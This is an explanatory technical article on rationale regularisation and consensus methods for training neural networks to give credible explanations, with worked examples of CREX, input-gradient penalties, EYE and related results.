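# Training neural networks to give credible explanations: rationale regularisation and consensus methods

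## What makes a prediction credible

Rationale regularisation and consensus methods train neural networks to base their predictions on evidence an expert would accept. Rationale regularisation adds a penalty during training when the explanation of a prediction differs from the evidence that people marked as relevant. Consensus methods require several networks, or several ways of explaining one network, to agree. Both address the problem that a network can give the right answer for a wrong reason. The usual measure of success, accuracy on examples held back from training, does not detect this.

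The standard illustration is a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the picture. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained it badly, on 20 photographs picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to features from an early layer of Inception, Google's pretrained image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight right and two wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of each picture led to the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned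 snow.

This case was a staged demonstration that used a linear model on features taken from a pretrained network, although *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites it as a deep image network that decides by snow. Ribeiro and colleagues also report an unstaged case, in which they trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but much of that came from words such as "Posting" in the message headers, which occurs in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. On web pages about the same subjects, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy was 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy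 would have favoured the version that did worse on the web pages.

Snow and "Posting" are shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many more. Networks that recognise cows on grass miss them on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data contains the same shortcuts, so only out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source, can expose them.

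Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy version of the problem, using pictures in which stars always sat in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position fit the training pictures equally well, so somebody has to supply information from outside the pictures about which rule to use. Rationale regularisation does this through the training loss.

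### Losses and penalties

A neural network classifier is a function *f* with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an input *x*, such as the words of a review turned into lists of numbers, and returns a probability for each class. Training changes the parameters in small steps intended to lower the training loss, a single number that measures how bad the current outputs are. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

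A regularisation penalty is a second term in that sum:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The constant λ controls the trade-off between prediction loss and the penalty. Most penalties keep the model simple by limiting the size of its parameters. In rationale regularisation, the penalty is an explanation loss, which grows as the explanations of the network's predictions differ more from what people marked.

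### Scoring the words of a review

A loss function can act on an explanation only if the explanation is expressed as numbers. These are usually attributions, which are scores that measure how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. For example, suppose a network gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.92 for the invented review "Clumsy plot ruins this sequel". Deleting "sequel" lowers the probability to 0.58, so the word's score is 0.34. Repeating this for every word gives the second row of the table.

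| | Clumsy | plot | ruins | this | sequel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "negative" | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Marked by a reader as a reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is right, but the word "sequel" accounts for half of the total score, even though it is not a criticism. Perhaps most sequels in the training data had bad reviews.

An explanation method is a procedure that computes attributions. The method used in the table is omission, which deletes a feature, runs the network again and records the change. It requires one extra run per word, and the shortened text may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

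Input gradients avoid the extra runs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature. Close to a given input, the network behaves roughly like a linear model, and the derivatives act as that model's weights. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents the method as giving high scores to the pixels where a small change would most change the prediction. Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

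Both methods fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′ (a black image, say) and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

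scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In the example, with a baseline of 0, *x* receives the full 1.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the husky paper, makes many copies of the input with random words or image patches missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most, and uses that model's weights as the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adds the features one at a time and records how the expected output changes at each step. A feature's score is the average change from adding it, taken over every possible order, and the scores sum to the difference between the actual output and the expected output when no features are known. Some networks already compute an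 attention weight for each word, which sets how much the word contributes to the next stage of processing, and researchers read those weights as scores.

Different methods can score the same prediction differently, and the details of a single method also matter. LIME "removes" an image patch by painting it over with an average colour. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that in the husky photograph this turns snow into an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow, and casts doubt on the importance that LIME gave to the snow there. The objection weakens LIME's explanation of that photograph more than the claim that the classifier relied on the background, because the classifier's answers on the 60 further photographs followed the background, and that result did not depend on LIME.

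### Rationales and credibility

The last row of the table is a rationale, the part of an input that a person marked as the reason for the correct label. Du and colleagues write it as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per word. In their example from a negative film review, the marked words include "miserable pacing and stray plot threads". A rationale depends on the task as well as the text. In their beer review example, the task is to rate appearance, so the rationale includes the sentence about colour and head but not the remarks on flavour and alcohol.

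Given a rationale, a simple explanation loss is the sum of the absolute values of the scores outside it. For the sequel review, this sum is 0.34. The cross-entropy is 0.08, so with λ = 0.5 the total loss is 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.25, and most of it comes from one word.

Credibility is the agreement between a model's explanation and what people know or have marked as relevant. Many papers call it plausibility. *Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2018) developed the idea for medical risk models, because doctors may understand a model and still reject its reasons. The paper informally defines a credible model as one whose reasons agree at least partly with well-established knowledge and which predicts no worse than its rivals. The second requirement protects against expert error, since a credible model should drop a feature that experts named if the data do not support it.

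The formal definition covers linear models and concerns groups of correlated features that all help prediction. Within such a group, most of the features that experts recognise should have nonzero weights, and most of the others should have zero weights. This need not reduce accuracy. For example, if x₁ and x₂ always take the same value, then θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ equals (θ₁ + θ₂)x₁, so the prediction loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. Putting all the weight on x₁, all of it on x₂ or half on each fits the data equally well. If doctors recognise x₁ as a risk factor but not x₂, a penalty can shift the weight to x₁ without making the predictions worse. When the features are imperfectly correlated, shifting the weight may reduce accuracy.

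In a linear model, the weights are both the explanation and the computation, so changing one changes the other. Du and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks with a training method called CREX, and they define a credible network as one whose explanations are consistent with well-established domain knowledge. But a deep network's explanations come from a separate procedure, such as omission or LIME, so they can be consistent with domain knowledge without reflecting what the network computes.

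### Faithfulness and reliance

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse it with plausibility, and that either can occur without the other. For example, an explanation that points to header words in the newsgroup classifier is faithful, though nobody would accept those words as a sound basis for the prediction. It is still a good explanation because it correctly exposes a bad model.

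An explanation can seem acceptable and still misrepresent the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on human-written justifications, writes a justification for each prediction. These justifications tend to sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model made the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

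Training on explanations makes this second case more likely, because a network can lower an explanation loss in two ways. It may stop relying on the unwanted feature, so that its output no longer depends on it. Or it may keep that dependence but change so that the explanation method scores it favourably. The flat function above shows how this can happen with gradients. At x = 2 a penalty on the gradient is zero, but the output still depends entirely on *x*. Omission can also miss dependence. If a review contains both "sequel" and "part two", and either is enough to produce the label, deleting one at a time changes nothing, so both score zero. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who deliberately trained networks to mimic another network's predictions while giving different explanations.

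People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human rationales fails for the same reason, since it measures what people expect. The usual alternative is an erasure test, which removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. However, Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the output may drop only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful in every case, and instead call for measures of how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

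### Warranted trust

Most builders want credible explanations because they want people to use the model. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust as warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. This can be tested by making the model better or worse and checking whether trust rises or falls with it. Users who trust a model because of its polished interface will go on trusting it after its predictions deteriorate, so their trust is unwarranted even if the model is good. Across many predictions of a single model, warranted trust is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong.

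On their account, trust in a model's reasoning requires that the user understand the true reasoning process and that this process match the user's idea of sound reasoning. A credible but unfaithful explanation makes the user feel that both conditions are met, even though the user does not understand the true process. The husky study does not settle whether explanations produce warranted trust. The number of students who trusted the bad classifier fell from 10 to 3, as it should have, but the study had no good classifier for comparison. Explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same figures.

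Warranted trust does not guarantee faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to accept predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting reflects nothing about how the model works.

So a builder who trains a network on its explanations has three separate questions to answer, and each needs its own evidence:

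1. Did the explanation change? Comparing attributions with rationales before and after training answers this.
2. Did the model's reliance change? For the film classifier, that means replacing "sequel" with "film" in a large number of reviews and seeing whether the output still moves.
3. Do people now trust the model when they should? This takes people who have something to lose from a wrong answer, and a mixture of right and wrong predictions for them to accept or reject.

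## Choosing what the penalty acts on

The penalty on the word "sequel" acted on omission scores, as the CREX method does. An explanation loss can also act on other measures of a feature's contribution, and Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, give a general form of the objective:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of [ L(f_θ(X), y) + λ × L_expl(expl_θ(X), expl_X) ]

The first term is the prediction loss on inputs *X* with labels *y*. In the second term, expl_θ(X) is the explanation that some method computes for a network with parameters θ, expl_X is the target that a person supplies, and L_expl measures the distance between the two. For example, Rieger and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign cases, but none of the cancers, showed a coloured patch such as a plaster, so they set the target score for the patch to zero. They warn that wrong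 targets produce a wrong model, just as wrong labels do.

Using this objective requires choosing how to compute the explanation. Training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, so the explanation must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the parameters produces a small, computable change in the scores. The choice of method determines how much computation training takes and whether people can give targets for groups of features as well as for single features.

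### The weights of a linear model

In a linear model, the penalty can act directly on the weights. Wang and colleagues designed a penalty called EYE, for "expert yielded estimates", to shift weight towards the features that doctors recognise. Experts list the known risk factors, and a vector *r* has a 1 for each known factor and a 0 for every other feature.

EYE builds on two standard penalties. The lasso adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Ridge adds up their squares and spreads weight evenly over correlated features, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². An obvious idea is to apply ridge to the known factors and the lasso to the rest. Wang and colleagues show that this mixture can fail when the weights are large. Squares grow faster than absolute values, so beyond a certain size it is cheaper to put further weight on an unknown feature.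 Their own formula avoids the problem:

eye(θ) = ‖(1 − r) ⊙ θ‖₁ + √( ‖(1 − r) ⊙ θ‖₁² + ‖r ⊙ θ‖₂² )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The term ‖(1 − r) ⊙ θ‖₁, or *U*, is the sum of the absolute weights of the unknown features. The term ‖r ⊙ θ‖₂, or *K*, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the known features. The penalty is therefore *U* + √(*U*² + *K*²).

Suppose x₁ is a known risk factor and x₂ is not, the two always take the same value, and the model fits the data best when their weights add up to 3. Then only the penalty determines how the model divides this total between them. The table compares three divisions. The mixed penalty is half the square of x₁'s weight plus the absolute value of x₂'s weight.

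| Weight on x₁ (known) | Weight on x₂ (unknown) | Lasso | Mixed penalty | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 4.24 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 6.00 |

The lasso penalty is the same for every division. The mixed penalty is lowest when most of the weight is on the unknown feature, and EYE is lowest when all of it is on the known one. Doubling every weight doubles every EYE value, so the division with the lowest value does not depend on the size of the weights. If both features are known, *U* is zero and *K* is smallest when they share the weight equally (2.12, against 3 for putting it all on one). If neither is known, EYE is 2*U*, which is a lasso penalty, so the weights stay sparse.

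Wang and colleagues made the preference for known factors weak to limit the harm from a mistaken list. Moving 0.1 of the weight from x₁ to x₂ raises the penalty only from 3 to 3.002, so when the two features differ slightly, modest evidence in the data can favour x₂.

The researchers first tested EYE on 100 synthetic datasets, each with about ten groups of roughly 20 highly correlated features. Their credibility score measures how far the weights in each group depart from the experts' list, so lower is better. EYE scored 0.44, a lasso that penalised unknown features more heavily scored 0.93, and the plain lasso scored 2.48. All three predicted about equally well, with an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The list could be wrong about whether a group mattered, but within each group the researchers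 had given the true weight to the listed features, so the test did not cover experts who choose the wrong feature from a group.

Wang and colleagues then used real patient records for two prediction tasks. The first was to predict which of 143,602 hospital stays would lead to infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium, from 4,739 yes-or-no features, including 264 known risk factors. About 1% of the stays did. The second was to predict deaths among 4,000 intensive-care patients from 130 features, 16 of them known risk factors. Average precision measures how close the known factors come to the top when all features are ranked by the size of their weights, and the best score is 1.

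| | Infection: average precision | Infection: AUC | Intensive care: average precision | Intensive care: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| Weighted lasso | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| Lasso | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Known factors only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |
| EYE, shuffled list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |

EYE ranked the known factors much higher than the other penalties did, and its AUC was within 0.015 of the best method's on each task. Using only the known factors made predictions much worse, especially for infections, so the other features also helped predict the outcomes.

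The last row shows a test with a placebo rationale, in which a random list replaced the experts' list. The random list still gave an average precision of 0.589 on the intensive-care data. Wang and colleagues suspect that many different subsets of features predict well because the features are so strongly correlated. In data like these, a high credibility score is weak evidence that the experts' knowledge contributed anything.

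### Input gradients

In a deep network, the input gradient can take the place of the weights. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise this gradient wherever a person has marked a feature as irrelevant. With *n* counting examples, *k* classes and *j* features, their loss is:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is cross-entropy, the middle term is the explanation loss, and the last is an ordinary ridge penalty. The annotation mask *A* contains 1 where feature *j* should not matter for example *n* and 0 elsewhere, so it marks the opposite of a rationale. Examples without annotation have only zeros in *A* and add nothing to the explanation loss. Because each example has its own mask, a word or pixel can be irrelevant in one example and relevant in another.

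The loss does not reward large gradients on relevant features, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

Ross and colleagues found that penalising the gradients of log probabilities worked better than penalising the gradients of the probabilities themselves. A likely reason is that a probability's gradient becomes very small when the network is confident. If a two-class network gives one class a probability of 0.99, the gradient of that probability is only about 0.01 times the gradient of the underlying score, so a penalty on it would have almost no effect. The gradient of the summed log probabilities is 0.98 times the score's gradient in magnitude.

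Penalising a gradient requires an extra round of differentiation. Ordinary training runs the network forward to compute the loss, then backward to find how each parameter affects it. With a gradient penalty, the loss also contains a derivative with respect to the input. One backward pass computes that derivative, and another finds how each parameter affects it, which involves second derivatives. According to Rieger and colleagues, this more than doubles the memory needed for a given network and batch of examples. Using gradients is still far faster than using LIME. On newsgroup posts, Ross and colleagues measured 0.0005 seconds for a gradient explanation and 2.59 seconds for a LIME one.

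The main experiments used planted decoys. In Decoy MNIST, each image of a handwritten digit has a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network gets 96% on ordinary digits without squares, and it returned to that level when trained with the penalty and a mask covering the squares. Because the shades in the test images were random, this result shows that the penalty changed how much the model relied on the squares and not only its explanations.

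A second dataset combined medical records of breast tumours with measurements of iris flowers, arranged so that the flower measurements also predicted the diagnosis. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test set. After they trained with a mask over those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

In both cases, the researchers knew exactly where the decoys were. A third experiment shows how much annotation the method may need. Ross and colleagues made tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule. Penalising the corner gradients made it learn the top-row rule, but this took masks for about 1,000 images, 5% of the data. When every training batch included some masked images, 50 were enough.

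The weight λ₁ is hard to choose, because a network that relies on decoys also scores well on validation data that contain them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction loss are about equal in size. In their tests, a λ₁ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but when the penalty was far larger than the prediction loss, the network did no better than guessing.

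Input gradients vanish where the output is flat. They also score features one at a time, which is awkward when a single feature, such as a pixel, means little by itself.

### Finding several models without annotation

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which features are misleading. For this case, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure they call find-another-explanation:

1. Train a network with an empty mask.
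2. For each example, mark the features whose gradients are at least some fraction of the largest one, often 0.67.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

This produces a series of networks that use different evidence, and an expert chooses among them. On the tiny images, the first two networks learned the two rules, and the third had no usable rule left and performed poorly. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy for ordinary digits, although nobody had marked the squares. Later networks sometimes went back to using the squares. On newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable from one network to the next.

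The procedure requires inspecting a few models instead of annotating many examples. It works only if the data contain more than one good way to predict the label and an expert can recognise the right one from its explanations.

### Features that matter only in combination

Suppose each digit class in a training set has its own colour, so all the 3s are one colour and all the 7s another. A mask cannot separate colour from shape, because the same pixels carry both. But a single pixel shows only colour, since shape appears only in groups of pixels. Penalising the network for relying on single pixels, but not on groups of them, would therefore discourage it from using colour.

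Rieger and colleagues do this with contextual decomposition, an explanation method that scores a chosen group of features together. It splits the network's output scores into two parts, β for the group's contribution and γ for everything else. The method computes both parts layer by layer, using a rule for each type of layer to divide that layer's output between them. The explanation loss is the distance between β and the target, summed over the groups a person has specified. For the coloured digits, the researchers sampled single pixels and set their targets to zero.

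One test used digits with the colours inverted, so that a network relying on colour would be wrong nearly every time. Without a penalty, accuracy was 0.2%. The contextual decomposition penalty raised it to 31.0%, where guessing gives 10%. The input-gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Expected gradients, another gradient-based method, reached 10.0%, but only by giving the same answer for every image. Only the contextual decomposition penalty made the network use shape, and only partly. On Decoy MNIST, where the misleading pixels are separate from the digit, the input-gradient penalty did as well as contextual decomposition, with 99.0% accuracy against 97.2%.

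The gain on the skin photographs was smaller. On test images without coloured patches, AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the photographs with patches out of the training data gave 0.88, so the penalty did only slightly better than this much simpler remedy. The input-gradient penalty lowered AUC to 0.75, but memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and try fewer settings for that network, so the comparison may understate how well that penalty can perform.

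Contextual decomposition took more time and memory than either the input-gradient penalty or no penalty in Rieger and colleagues' measurements on Decoy MNIST. One pass through the training data took 17.1 seconds with contextual decomposition, 11.2 with the input-gradient penalty and 4.7 with no penalty. They nevertheless present low computational demand as a main advantage of their method, since it needs no second derivatives. They report an advantage when only the last layers of a pretrained network are trained, as with the skin photographs, because a gradient penalty still requires backpropagation through the frozen layers to the input, while contextual decomposition does not.

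Another obstacle is that contextual decomposition needs special rules for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which introduced expected gradients, argues that contextual decomposition may be difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks. Most current language models use attention.

### A second network that selects the rationale

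Another approach trains a second network, called a rationale extractor, to select the words that explain a prediction. In REFER, a framework by Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, the extractor scores every word and keeps a fixed percentage with the highest scores. The extractor and the classifier are separate networks, but they train together on four losses:

- The task loss is the classifier's cross-entropy on the full text.
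- The sufficiency loss is high if the classifier does worse on the selected words alone than on the full text.
- The comprehensiveness loss is high if removing the selected words does little harm to the prediction.
- The plausibility loss is high if the extractor's scores differ from the human rationale.

The plausibility loss trains only the extractor. Without the sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses, the extractor could learn to imitate human rationales while the classifier relied on other words.

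A tiny change in the scores usually leaves the selected words unchanged, so the derivative of the selection is zero and cannot guide training. REFER estimates a useful derivative by shifting the scores in a direction that depends on the loss and comparing the selections before and after the shift.

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini tested REFER on e-SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the explanation losses raised agreement with human rationales from 0.25 to 0.79 on token F1, a word-overlap score with a maximum of 1. It also made the predictions depend more on the selected words. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 90.5% to 90.3%. On out-of-distribution data, it fell from 74.7% to 74.1% for sentence pairs from more varied sources, and from 67.1% to 66.1% for pairs designed to defeat shortcuts such as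 shared words.

The paper's abstract claims better accuracy on both familiar and new data, but these comparisons do not support that. It also claims a 3% gain in a combined score over earlier methods on a question-answering dataset, but UNIREX, an older framework, scores slightly higher in the detailed results (0.813 against 0.808). REFER does show that a network can learn to produce explanations that match human rationales and also affect its predictions, though this requires training a second network.

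Recent work on extractors includes *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), which trains the classifier only on the unaltered text so that learning to produce rationales does not interfere with classification.

### Attention weights and current practice

In networks that already compute attention weights, applying the penalty to them takes the least computation, because it needs no extra pass or second derivatives. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) penalised the squared difference between the human rationale and the weights from one attention head in the eighth layer of the language model BERT. The penalty applied only to posts that were labelled offensive or hateful and had a human rationale.

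On 20,148 English posts, the F1 score for agreement between the highlighted words and the rationales, counting matches that overlap by more than half, rose to 0.539, compared with 0.130 for ordinary BERT and 0.222 for the best earlier method. The classification F1 score stayed about the same, at 0.682 compared with 0.674. Removing the highlighted words reduced the model's performance by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 for ordinary BERT. The explanations therefore changed a lot, but there was no evidence that the model relied more on the words it highlighted. A network can satisfy a penalty on one layer's attention without changing how it makes predictions.

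Attention is nevertheless a common choice in recent work on text. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes attention regularisation as the way recent studies have trained BERT-like models on rationales. Much of this work concerns hate speech, including *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which deals with annotators who mark different words, and *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026). For document search, *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) aligns attention with the passages that people marked as evidence.

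Some recent methods replace part or all of the human annotation. *X-MuTeST* (2026) trains attention first on human rationales, then on targets generated by its own explanation method. For images, *Learning to Look* (2025) compares a network's heat maps with masks drawn by a model trained on images and text. The penalty then also trains the network to copy that model's mistakes.

Gradient-based penalties are also still used. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) put four explanation methods into the same loss and compared them on English posts and posts that mix Hindi and English. In the table, F1 measures classification, and agreement measures how much the model's top-ranked words overlap with the human rationales.

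| Explanation in the loss | Work per explanation | English: F1 | English: agreement | Hindi–English: F1 | Hindi–English: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.82 | not given | 0.83 | not given |
| Attention | none beyond the prediction | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Input times gradient | one backward pass | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 15 gradient steps | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
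| LIME | up to 128 altered copies | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

The classification scores differ by at most 0.02 within each dataset, which is too little to favour any of the methods. Agreement varies much more, but attention ranks first on the English posts and LIME on the mixed-language ones. The table also omits agreement scores for the unpenalised models, so it does not show how much of the agreement came from the penalty. On this evidence, attention clearly needs less computation but is not clearly more accurate.

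## Training a text classifier with rationales: the CREX method

CREX trains a text classifier with a penalty on omission scores. Du and colleagues presented it in November 2019 at ICDM, a data mining conference. It uses only the network's outputs on full and shortened texts, but it needs many such outputs.

CREX adds three losses to the prediction loss. The confident loss applies to the words outside the rationale, the uncertain loss to the network's output when the whole rationale is missing, and the sparsity loss to unannotated texts.

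### Scoring a phrase by leaving it out

CREX applies omission to phrases. Let *f*_y(x) be the probability that the network gives the correct label *y* for the text *x*, and let *x*∖*t* be the text without phrase *t*. The score is:

eₜ = f_y(x) − f_y(x∖t)

A positive score means the phrase supports the label, and a negative score means the phrase counts against it. Scoring phrases helps when words carry evidence only in combination, as in "not funny", where neither word is a criticism on its own.

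For long texts, Du and colleagues delete one sentence at a time rather than one word. A review of 600 words in 30 sentences then needs 30 extra runs instead of 600. But all the words in a sentence share one score. If "tedious" and "sequel" occur in the same sentence, the penalty cannot discourage the network from using "sequel" without also affecting "tedious".

Both probabilities in the formula come from the same network, so training can shrink a positive score either by lowering the probability for the full text or by raising the probability for the shortened text. The prediction loss discourages the first option because it makes the prediction worse. The penalty therefore effectively trains the network to make the same prediction with or without the irrelevant phrase.

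### The three explanation losses

The confident loss is the sum of the absolute scores outside the rationale. With rₜ = 1 for a marked phrase and rₜ = 0 for any other, it is:

L_conf = Σₜ (1 − rₜ) × |eₜ|

The absolute value matters because a network relies on an irrelevant word just as much when the word counts against a label as when it counts in favour. Phrases inside the rationale add nothing to the loss, so the loss does not restrict how much each of them influences the prediction.

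Single deletions still miss redundant cues, such as "sequel" and "part two" in the same review. The uncertain loss covers this case by deleting the entire rationale at once and penalising the network if it still favours one label. A network that relies on "sequel" and "part two" would have a high loss, because both cues remain in the text and it would confidently predict "negative".

Without its evidence, the network should split its probability about evenly between the labels. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions *p* and *q*, can express how far an answer is from that even split:

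KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. An answer of 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.37 from an even split between two labels, compared with 0.02 for an answer of 0.6 and 0.4.

The uncertain loss acts on the network's behaviour rather than its attributions, so it is harder to satisfy without changing which words the network relies on. But a text with its main evidence cut out looks different from an ordinary review, so a network could learn to be unsure about texts with gaps and still use "sequel" in complete ones.

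Where no rationale exists, CREX uses the sparsity loss instead, which penalises the scores of all the phrases and, like the lasso, tends to reduce many of them to zero. This assumes that a good explanation is short. The loss does not specify which words the explanation should contain, so a network that relies only on the word "sequel" also meets the sparsity goal.

The full objective is a weighted sum:

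total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × confident loss + λ₂ × uncertain loss + λ₃ × sparsity loss

Annotated texts contribute to the confident and uncertain losses, and the others contribute to the sparsity loss. A dataset can therefore contain both kinds.

### One training step on four words

Take the invented review "Dull heist film flops", which has the label "negative". A reader has marked "Dull" and "flops" as the reasons. The network gives "negative" a probability of 0.85, and deleting each word in turn gives these scores:

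| | Dull | heist | film | flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "negative" without the word | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Omission score | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Rationale | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution to the confident loss | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The step then runs as follows:

1. The prediction loss is −ln 0.85, or 0.16.
2. The confident loss is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.
3. Deleting both marked words leaves "heist film". Suppose the network gives this a probability of 0.30 for "negative". The answer leans towards "positive", and its KL divergence from an even split is 0.08.
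4. With λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 1, the total loss is 0.16 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.39.
5. Training changes the parameters slightly to reduce this total.

After many such steps on many reviews, "heist" and "film" should make little difference to the answer, and "heist film" alone should get a probability near 0.5. If nobody had annotated this review, the sparsity loss would apply to all four words and equal 0.70.

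The same example shows why the penalty weights cannot be too large. A network that outputs 0.5 for every text has omission scores of zero and is maximally uncertain when the rationale is missing. Its confident and uncertain losses are therefore both zero, and its total loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The network in the example has a lower total loss than this when λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1. When both are 3, its total loss rises to 0.86, which is higher than the constant network's. Du and colleagues found that too large a weight does harm, as Ross and colleagues did with gradients.

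### What CREX changed

Du and colleagues tested the method on film and beer reviews. They used three network architectures, including a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in neighbouring words, and a self-attention network, which relates each word to all the others. They trained each network three times.

CREX moved the networks' attributions closer to the human rationales on both datasets, while accuracy on held-out reviews from the same source hardly changed. The networks did not have to give up accuracy for credibility, but the usual test score alone would have given no reason to use CREX.

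The benefit appeared on film reviews from a different source, the data science site Kaggle. The CNN's accuracy there rose from 74.3% to 78.4%. The self-attention network's rose only from 74.7% to 75.2%, which could be due to chance with three runs. The paper's abstract describes a significant increase in accuracy on new data, which fits the CNN's results much better than the self-attention network's.

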